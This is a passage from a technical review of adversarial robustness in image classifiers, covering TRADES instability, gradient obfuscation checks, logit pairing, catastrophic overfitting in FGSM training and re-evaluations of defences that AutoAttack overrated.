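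Zhang and colleagues tested how much β matters by training CIFAR-10 networks and attacking them with 20-step PGD. Raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.01% to 81.72%. They concluded that any value from 1 to 10 works well, and used 1 and 6 in their other experiments. Recent papers still use both values. *SORA* (2026) sets β to 6 throughout, while *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of training choices, fixes it at 1 so that TRADES doesn't have an extra setting to tune.

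### Two runs with the same settings

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES sometimes gives a model far more accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. Whether this happens can depend on chance. They trained two models on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with identical settings and different random seeds:

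| Run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41% | 20.27% | 4.14 |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 10.42% | 18.30 |

A developer who chose between them using PGD-10 would keep the unstable model and lose 9.85 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. The selection-loss inequality limits this loss to the difference between the gaps, 14.16 points. The actual loss is 4.31 points smaller because the unstable model led by that much under PGD-10.

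Gowal and colleagues also chose between seeds this way, using PGD-40. This helps a developer avoid an unlucky run when the weak attack ranks the two runs correctly, but here it would select the unlucky one.

### Which settings produce unstable runs

Li and colleagues repeated training ten times under different settings and counted the unstable runs:

| Setting | Unstable runs |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10 of 10 |
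| β = 3, batch size 256, learning rate 0.1 | 7 of 10 |
| Batch size 512 | 0 of 10 |

Lower β, smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more likely, and it was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. These settings are ordinary, and β = 1 is one of the two values Zhang and colleagues used.

A search over these settings with PGD-10 would tend to favour the unstable ones. Suppose every regular run scores like the first model above and every unstable run like the second. A setting with seven unstable runs in ten then averages 27.4% under PGD-10, and a setting with none averages 24.4%. The search would choose the first setting, although it averages only 13.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 20.3% for the second. Averaging over seeds reduces ordinary noise but doesn't fix this error, because PGD-10 inflates the scores of most of the first setting's seeds.

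An automated search would make things worse, because once it has found a few high scores at low β, it will try more configurations nearby, and most of those will be unstable too. Low β also tends to raise accuracy on unaltered images, so a developer who scores candidates on accuracy both with and without an attack has two reasons to choose it.

Li and colleagues also compare two values of β, using a learning rate that falls during training. With β = 1 the model scored 28.80% under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack. With β = 3 it scored 28.49% and 22.86%. Choosing β by PGD-10 would lower accuracy under AutoAttack by 18.04 points, just below the inequality's limit of 18.35. The two PGD-10 scores differ by less than the random error on 10,000 test images, so a careful developer would treat them as tied and might then pick β = 1 for its accuracy on unaltered images.

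### A training attack that stops too early

Li and colleagues examined the attack used in training and the gradients it follows, and attributed the overestimation to gradient obfuscation. The TRADES loss allows this because its second term penalises only the changes in the model's output that the training attack finds. If the loss becomes rough around an image, PGD stops where the output has barely changed. The penalty then falls, and the next weight update does not correct the larger changes nearby. PGD-10 follows much the same gradients during validation, so it also stops too early, and accuracy under it rises.

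This account fits the settings in the table but doesn't fully explain them. With a low β, training does less to keep the model's answers steady around each image. Small batches and high learning rates make the weight updates noisier, which probably makes a run more likely to enter a rough region.

To detect the problem, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, had proposed it as a measure of how well an attack has done its job. Let $x$ be the original image, $x^k$ the attacked image after $k$ steps, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x^k$. Then

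$$c(x^k) = \max_{x' \in x + S}\ (x' - x^k) \cdot g = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - (x^k - x)\cdot g$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. FOSC is the largest further rise in loss that the current gradient predicts within the budget. It is never negative. A value of zero means that the gradient offers no way to improve the attack, and a high value means that the attack stopped with a lot still to gain.

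The two-input classifier from the first section shows how it works. The budget is 1, and the loss is minus the score:

| Attacked input | Score | Gradient of the loss | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), reached by FGSM | 1.0 | (0, −0.8) | 1.6 |
| (1, −0.5), reached by PGD in three steps | −0.2 | (1.5, −0.8) | 0.4 |
| (1, −1), the worst permitted input | −0.6 | (2, −0.8) | 0 |

FGSM failed to fool this classifier, and the FOSC of 1.6 shows that the failure came from the attack. A developer can get this warning without running a stronger attack, by computing roughly one more gradient per image.

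Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD-10. They attacked the test images, sorted them into 20 groups by FOSC, and found that accuracy fell and loss rose almost linearly as FOSC approached zero. Loss was a poorer measure, because strong attacks on different images ended at very different loss values.

FOSC misses some kinds of obfuscation. When rounding or a saturated loss makes the gradient zero, FOSC is also zero, even though PGD never moves. So FOSC can detect gradients that point the wrong way, but a low value doesn't prove that the gradients are useful. It also scales with the gradient, so one threshold may not suit two models with very different confidence. FOSC also changes during normal training. Wang and colleagues found much lower values at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so a threshold based on the first few epochs would probably cause false alarms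 later.

Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, built FOSC into a testing tool as a check to run before compute-intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have obfuscated gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many obfuscated models passed the check, which a developer would also want to know.

### Recovery, and noise as a remedy

Some of Li and colleagues' unstable runs recovered on their own later in training. If unstable models score higher under PGD-10 than regular ones, this recovery will look like a sudden loss of robustness. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy will then save an unstable model from before the recovery, even though the final one could be sound.

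Drawing on this recovery, Li and colleagues recommend monitoring FOSC during training and adding Gaussian noise to the input images whenever FOSC rises above a threshold. The noise is meant to move the network out of the unstable state so that the developer doesn't have to restart the run. They also suggest the simpler options of increasing β or the batch size, lowering the learning rate, and retraining with another seed. A larger β, however, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

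### Why Square Attack notices

Square Attack helped to expose the unstable models because it does not use gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, in *Square Attack* (2019), designed it to move in large jumps, which small bumps in the loss hardly affect. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, each raising or lowering the pixel values by the full budget. Each later step changes one square, shifting every colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit of the budget. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

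Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network for an ℓ∞ budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under an ℓ2 budget, which limits the total size of the change, and found a clear case of misleading gradients. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, the network kept 79.6% accuracy under PGD from one starting point, 59.8% under PGD from 100 starting points, and 16.7% under Square Attack. So even a sound defence can have misleading gradients outside the threat model it was trained for.

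### Logit pairing

A defence much like TRADES had gone wrong in a similar way in 2018. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training for differences between a model's logits on an unaltered image and on an attacked copy of it:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\|f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|^2$$

$J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $m$ the number of images in the batch, $f$ the logits, $\tilde{x}_i$ the attacked version of image $x_i$, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Unlike TRADES, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) compares logits instead of probabilities, and its training attack isn't designed to maximize the difference that the penalty measures.

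On ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the model choose a particular wrong class. Their version of ordinary adversarial training reached 3.9%. They tried eight kinds of attack, but none took more than ten steps.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for longer on the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, the attack reached its target class 98.6% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Plots showed that the loss surface around test images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, which slowed PGD but didn't stop it. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied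 that their published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the published 27.9% and the 0.6% may not describe the same network.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more models and also searched over PGD's own settings. They included two cheaper methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Mosbach and colleagues trained these models themselves, because no official versions existed. Their results on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual budget, include the following:

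| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, otherwise trained on unaltered images | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images attacked | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Adversarial training, all images attacked | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The longer attacks also used steps twice as large. A developer who chose a method with the ten-step attack would pick logit squeezing, which needs the least computation of the four, and lose 9 points compared with ALP. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an ALP model released by Kannan and colleagues scored higher under the ten-step attack than a model trained entirely on attacked images (31.8% against 25.5%), but much lower under the strongest attack (3.6% against 16.3%).

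Despite these falls, ALP itself beat plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 88.0% for adversarial training on attacked images only. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether these small gains were real or came from remaining distortion of the loss.

PGD needed a great deal of computation to expose the weaknesses of logit squeezing. On MNIST, the default attack left accuracy at 70.6%. More and larger steps lowered it to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts lowered it to 5.0%. Attacking an image that survived every restart took 2 million gradient evaluations. A single run of SPSA left accuracy at 54.1%, presumably because the bumps hindered it too. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran Square Attack once on the same model, with at most 20,000 queries per image, and lowered accuracy to 2.6%.

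These models also give reason to doubt noise as a remedy. Kannan and colleagues' best results with clean logit pairing relied on adding Gaussian noise to the training images, and Mosbach and colleagues trained both of the methods that need less computation with it, but the gradients still misled PGD. Li and colleagues use noise differently, in response to a warning during TRADES training, but a developer who uses their remedy should still test the result with an attack that doesn't need gradients.

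### How far the results carry over

TRADES and logit pairing both reward a model for keeping its outputs similar, and the model can satisfy either penalty at the points the attack searches without being robust elsewhere. The same problem can arise without such a penalty. GAIRAT, introduced in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), gives more weight to training images that lie close to the decision boundary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj et al., 2021) found it more vulnerable than ordinary adversarial training, even though PGD with 200 very small steps barely reduced its accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports that GAIRAT held up under PGD and APGD but did much worse under FAB, Square Attack and APGD with the DLR loss. More attack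 steps were enough to expose ALP on ImageNet, but a developer would have learned little about GAIRAT from them.

Sometimes the weak attack is uninformative rather than misleading. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) varied β from 1 to 5 in a modified version of TRADES on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD-20 hardly changed, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose with β and then dipped slightly at 5. A developer tuning β with PGD-20 would choose almost at random, rather than systematically choosing the worst value.

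The detailed results on TRADES come mostly from CIFAR-100, where instability is more common, and they don't show that the method usually fails. In Zhang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, β = 6 beat β = 1 by about 7.5 points whether PGD ran for 20 steps or 1,000. The counts of unstable runs are also small. If none of ten runs is unstable, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

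Even a low rate of unstable runs matters when a search keeps only the highest-scoring model. If 5% of runs are unstable, a batch of ten will contain none about 60% of the time, and the setting will look safe. A search that trains 50 models has a 92% chance of producing at least one unstable run. If that run's model gains 4 points under PGD-10, as Li and colleagues' did, the search may well select it.

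## How does a model overfit to the attack it was trained against?

TRADES produces false robustness in some runs but not others. Training on FGSM can produce it almost every time once the budget is large enough, because FGSM takes only one gradient step, and a model can learn to defeat such a limited search without becoming robust.

Researchers use "overfitting" for two different failures of adversarial training, and developers need a different check for each. A model can overfit to the attack, so that it withstands the training attack but not a stronger one, even on its own training images. It can also overfit to the training images, which researchers call robust overfitting, so that its robust accuracy keeps rising on those images while it falls on new ones.

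### Label leaking

An attack should never make a classifier more accurate, but Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a model for which FGSM did. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet and attacked half the images in every batch. They trained one version with FGSM and another with a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class the model considers least likely. They then tested each version with its own training attack:

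| ε (out of 255) | FGSM | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 72.8% |
| 8 | 88.7% | 73.4% |
| 16 | 87.0% | 72.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. With only one step, the pattern is so regular that the model can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with the least-likely-class attack, which doesn't use the correct label, and with multi-step attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied.

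Avoiding label leaking didn't make the model robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained a model with the least-likely-class step, then attacked it with ten small steps of the same kind at ε = 8. Its accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary model.

Label leaking can also be too small to notice. The MNIST classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images, but FGSM caused so many errors that accuracy was still lower under attack than on unaltered images. Accuracy that rises under attack is therefore a clear warning of label leaking, which can also occur when accuracy falls.

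Label leaking may not require the attack to use the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack didn't use that label, and offers another explanation. At some small budgets, the gradients at the unaltered and attacked images were slightly negatively correlated. Moving in FGSM's direction can then lower the loss and help the model.

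### Catastrophic overfitting

The two-input classifier from the first section shows how training on FGSM can first help and then do harm. Give its product term an adjustable weight $c$:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = 1.2 - x_1 - 0.2\,x_2 + c\,x_1 x_2$$

At the original input (0, 0), the slope doesn't depend on $c$, so FGSM always jumps to (1, 1), where the score is exactly $c$. If training can adjust only $c$, it will keep raising it, because that raises the score on the attacked input:

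| $c$ | Score after FGSM | Lowest score within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, at (1, 1) |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2, at (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1, at (1, −1) |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.6, at (1, −1) |
| 2 | 2.0 | −1.6, at (1, −1) |

The classifier is right when its score is positive, so a small increase in $c$ makes it robust. Once $c$ reaches 0.4, it misclassifies the input (1, −1), but its score after FGSM keeps improving. At $c = 2$, the attacked input scores higher than the original, which scores 1.2.

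Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found a similar reversal in real networks and named it catastrophic overfitting. During FGSM training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero, even on the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 through such a collapse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It happened around epoch 23 of 30, and they measured the change on test images:

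| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, so one step finds the worst permitted change. A value near 0 means the gradients are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the rest of the budget. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was still a good training attack.

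On a plot of FGSM accuracy, the collapse looks like a large improvement. A developer who used FGSM to choose a checkpoint would pick one from after epoch 23 and lose 40.1 points of accuracy under PGD. Testing with FGSM would not reveal the mistake, even on new images. Training with PGD-10 under the same conditions produced no collapse, and the network ended with 50.48% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

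Even a small, shallow network can collapse this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't trace the collapse to individual filters in deeper networks.

### Shorter steps and straighter losses

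Wong and colleagues' main remedy was to start FGSM from a random point inside the budget. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Unaltered images | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 min |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
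| FGSM from a random point, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues implemented early stopping by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and ending training when it collapsed. This preserved a fair amount of robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points. The random start did better on both measures, but its success depended on the step size, and the collapse returned with a step of 16/255.

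Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped because the model then trains on examples from all over the permitted region, whereas plain FGSM only produces examples at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner. The network reached 50.64%, about the same as with ordinary PGD, so the variety of examples did not explain the benefit.

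They argued instead that the random start shortens the average change, because part of the FGSM step only undoes the initial random move and the projection cuts off whatever exceeds the budget. For a step of size α on an image with $d$ values, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With Wong and colleagues' step of 1.25ε, the right side is 0.89 times the length of a full FGSM change, or about 7/255 per pixel instead of 8/255. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model using FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, the model reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for training with a random start and 36.35% for training with the full step.

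A shorter step prevents the problem only at smaller perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, training with a random start worked up to a budget of 9/255 but left 0% accuracy at 10/255. Even training with two-step PGD collapsed at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to keep the loss close to linear within the budget. The penalty is one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

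### One-step training at larger budgets

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* proposes changing the shape of the step. Its method, ℓp-FGSM, moves pixel values with small gradients by less than the full ε:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, and the operations apply to each entry separately. As $p$ grows, the method approaches FGSM. In the two-input classifier with $c = 1$, the slope along $x_2$ is a fifth of the slope along $x_1$. With $p = 3$, the step ends near (0.97, 0.43), where the score is 0.56, compared with 1.0 at FGSM's point. The smaller move along $x_2$ therefore makes a better attack.

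The paper links catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. It measures concentration with a participation ratio, $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, which equals the number of inputs when all gradient entries have the same size and 1 when only one entry is nonzero. This ratio drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting occurs. The method lowers $p$ for images whose gradients are concentrated, and training takes only about 2% longer than with FGSM.

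The paper trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 three times for each setting and tested them with AutoAttack at the training budget. N-FGSM, one of the methods it compares, starts from stronger noise than Wong and colleagues' random start and doesn't project the result back into the budget:

| ε (out of 255) | FGSM | FGSM, random start | N-FGSM | ℓp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.72% | 71.47% | 73.14% | 76.14% |
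| 4 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
| 8 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

At 4/255, plain FGSM was the second most robust of the four methods, less than a point behind the best, but at 8/255 it had no robustness left. A developer who tuned at a small budget and then trained at a larger one would have had no warning of this collapse. Accuracy on unaltered images would not have revealed it either. At 16/255, the collapsed FGSM network had the highest accuracy of the four on those images, at 74.61%, compared with 58.43% for ℓp-FGSM.

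ℓp-FGSM at 8/255 is the defence from the first section that scored 51.31% under PGD-50. Some of the gap between that score and AutoAttack's 42.43% may come from differences between training runs. In the PGD results, the random-start method scores 0.00% at 8/255, but in the AutoAttack results it scores 35.77%. AutoAttack could hardly leave that much accuracy on networks that PGD had reduced to zero, so the two sets of results almost certainly describe different networks.

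*FastAT Benchmark* offers a cleaner comparison because it ran every attack on the same networks. It trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images, and averaged the results over three seeds. These are five of its methods:

| Training method | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIET, one step | 56.69% | 49.99% | 6.70 |
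| PGD with averaged weights | 55.05% | 50.49% | 4.56 |
| SSAT, one step | 52.40% | 38.33% | 14.07 |
| PGD | 48.35% | 44.33% | 4.02 |
| FGSM | 42.99% | 37.28% | 5.71 |

LIET, which removes information about the label from the training attack, had the highest PGD-10 accuracy in the benchmark, while PGD training with averaged weights had the highest AutoAttack accuracy. LIET's AutoAttack accuracy was only half a point lower, and it took over 60% less time to train. But a developer using PGD-10 to choose between SSAT and plain PGD training would pick SSAT, which scored four points higher on that attack, even though it scored six points lower under AutoAttack.

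Plain FGSM kept 37.28% in this benchmark, probably because the PGD-10 check selected a checkpoint from before any collapse. Such a check limits the accuracy lost to a collapse but doesn't recover the accuracy that later training would have added. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* used the benchmark's setup to train with FGSM, a noisy start and a penalty on changes in the logits. On one of three seeds, validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37 of 100. That seed's best checkpoint, from epoch 33, reached 39.21% under AutoAttack, while the other two seeds reached 49.34%. With the ℓp step instead of FGSM's, none of the three seeds collapsed.

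The ℓp step does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting either. On CIFAR-100, the setting that worked on CIFAR-10 led to catastrophic overfitting late in training when used without the noisy start and the penalty. The PGD-10 check had saved a better checkpoint by then.

### Fine-tuning a model that is already robust

FGSM is much safer when the network starts out robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned two transformer networks, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, on five smaller datasets, using either FGSM or PGD-7. Others had already adversarially trained both networks on ImageNet at 4/255. Zhao and Bagchi tried updating all the weights, as well as three methods that update only a few, including linear probing, which trains only the final classification layer.

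At a perturbation limit of 8/255, fine-tuning Swin-B with FGSM instead of PGD lowered its average accuracy under PGD-10 by 1.39 points and raised it on unaltered images by 1.21 points. At 4/255, accuracy under PGD-10 was 0.39 points lower. FGSM took about a quarter of the time. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories, fine-tuning Swin-B took an average of 192 minutes with FGSM and 776 with PGD.

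The result held under AutoAttack on two of the datasets, using 1,000 images from each. At 8/255, average accuracy on dog breeds was 25.9% after FGSM fine-tuning and 26.4% after PGD fine-tuning. On flowers it was 41.1% and 41.5%. Random starts and GradAlign did not improve robustness on Caltech256, and GradAlign took 51% longer than plain FGSM.

The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, as these PGD-10 results for Swin-B on Caltech256 show:

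| ε (out of 255) | All weights, PGD | All weights, FGSM | Final layer only, PGD | Final layer only, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.52% | 63.64% | 71.41% | 71.30% |
| 8 | 50.42% | 50.13% | 53.43% | 52.30% |
| 16 | 34.45% | 24.45% | 31.07% | 27.23% |

When Zhao and Bagchi updated all the weights with FGSM, catastrophic overfitting began at 12/255. When they updated only the final layer, it never appeared, even at 32/255. They suggest that training fewer weights keeps the network from changing its features enough to collapse. At 32/255, training with FGSM still gave less than half the accuracy of training with PGD (5.01% against 10.88%), simply because FGSM is a weaker training attack at that distance.

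Robust starting weights seem to matter as well. A ResNet-50 that Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch with FGSM on Caltech256 at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness. Pretraining alone doesn't make FGSM safe. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* also lists results for a ResNet-50 that started from pretrained ImageNet weights, apparently ordinary ones, and then trained with FGSM on ImageNet for 15 epochs. It kept 25.86% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255.

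Two features of the study make FGSM look better than it might in practice. The reported savings don't count the adversarial pretraining. Zhao and Bagchi also report each run's highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, so a model that collapsed in its last epochs would still be scored on its best epoch. Their training curves show no such collapse at 8/255 or below, but at 12/255 and above the reported accuracy is higher than that of the finished models.

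### Robust overfitting

Training with PGD largely avoids catastrophic overfitting, but a model can still overfit to its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, adversarial training continues to lower the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. Deep networks trained without adversarial attacks show surprisingly little of this overfitting, and developers often train them until they make no errors on the training data.

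On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, stopping early reduced the error rate on attacked test images from 31.1% to 28.4%. This 2.7-point difference is small compared with a collapse to zero robust accuracy, but large enough to change which method looks best. With an earlier checkpoint, the original PGD method matched the best methods of the time, so some of their apparent advantage may have come from comparing them with an overtrained baseline. Rice and colleagues also found that the effect depends closely on the learning rate schedule.

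Preventing catastrophic overfitting doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with FGSM and GradAlign for up to 200 epochs without a collapse, but robustness on test images declined slightly when they trained for more than 30. Robustness also declined slowly over 200 epochs of training with ℓp-FGSM.

### Choosing a checkpoint with a weak attack

A fairly weak attack can be enough to detect robust overfitting, because the developer needs new images, not a stronger attack. If a network trained with PGD-10 has fitted its training images too closely, PGD-10 on validation images will usually show the decline in robust accuracy. PGD-10 probably overestimates robustness by similar amounts at neighbouring checkpoints of a stable run, so it should rank them correctly. It may rank them wrongly when a TRADES run becomes unstable and the overestimate suddenly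 grows.

Detecting catastrophic overfitting requires an attack that searches better for adversarial examples, and testing on new images doesn't help. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, accuracy against FGSM doubled on unseen test images. But PGD reveals the collapse even on training images, so Wong and colleagues could check for it on a small training batch.

This check takes little computation. FGSM training needs two backward passes per image, one for the attack and one for the weights, or 98,000 per epoch for 49,000 images. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images adds 10,000 passes, about 10%, and can detect both kinds of overfitting. Running it on a single batch of 128 training images instead adds about 1%, but can detect only catastrophic overfitting.

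PGD-10 can still miss a collapse. *FastAT Benchmark* used it to choose checkpoints for ELLE, a one-step method that encourages the loss to be linear near each image. Over three seeds, ELLE averaged 50.74% under PGD-10 and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 3.46 and 25.27 points. If two seeds behaved alike and one failed, the failed network would have scored about 47% under PGD-10 and 3% under AutoAttack. By the same calculation, it would have scored about 37% under PGD-50 and about 25% under the CR Attack, the faster substitute for AutoAttack.

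## How can evaluators tell whether the final attack is strong enough?

Most comparisons so far have used AutoAttack as the final test, but it can also make a weak defence look strong. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defence that kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The leading models on RobustBench had 73.71% and 42.67%. Within months, an attack adapted to the defence reduced the released version's accuracy to 11% and 14%.

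### A defence that AutoAttack overrated

The defence gives the network four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to each. It also takes separate predictions from many of the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the last layer hardly affected predictions from earlier layers, so they hoped an attacker would have to fool many layers at once.

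A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest class score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores across the layers. The final score for a class is its third-highest result, so one overconfident layer can't decide the answer. But this also makes gradients less useful, because a small change to the image can change which layer's result is third.

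Fort and Lakshminarayanan used separate attacks for development and final testing, as is usual. During development they ran the first two attacks in AutoAttack, often on only 128 images. They saved AutoAttack's version for randomised models until the end and did no tuning against it. This kept them from fitting the defence to the final test, but it didn't ensure that the test was strong enough.

Their headline figures may also be too high for another reason. For the best CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training, accuracy was 37.32% after the last attack but 48.16% in the final result. The final figure probably comes from classifying the attacked images again with new random noise, which gives the model another chance to classify them correctly.

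Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), a different team from the inventors of TRADES, trained the defence with its released code for *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They attacked 100 images from each dataset and averaged ten runs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
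| + attacking a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similar APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Ordinary PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped it cope with the randomness. The largest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average while making the adversarial examples. Many of those examples also worked against the unmodified defence, so CrossMax had been preventing the attack from finding them. Plots of the loss around an image showed tall spikes, most of which disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the random noise constant.

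The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. A developer who used AutoAttack to choose between this model and the new defence would have picked the new defence and lost about 33 percentage points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also pointed out that attacks on their model produced changes people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target class was "cat". Attacks on many robust models do this, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same was true of an earlier defence, ME-Net, even though it was only modestly robust.

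The first version of the re-evaluation also had an error. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous one's output, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. To prevent such errors, Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program that does not depend on the attack.

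### Thirteen defences and what their tests missed

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had found similar mistakes in thirteen defences from leading conferences. By then, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen using only known techniques. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams replied and confirmed the results.

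The original evaluations had failed for different reasons. These are some of the image defences, with budgets that vary from row to row:

| Defence | Problem with the earlier attack | Earlier accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | too few steps, and too short | 48% | 0% |
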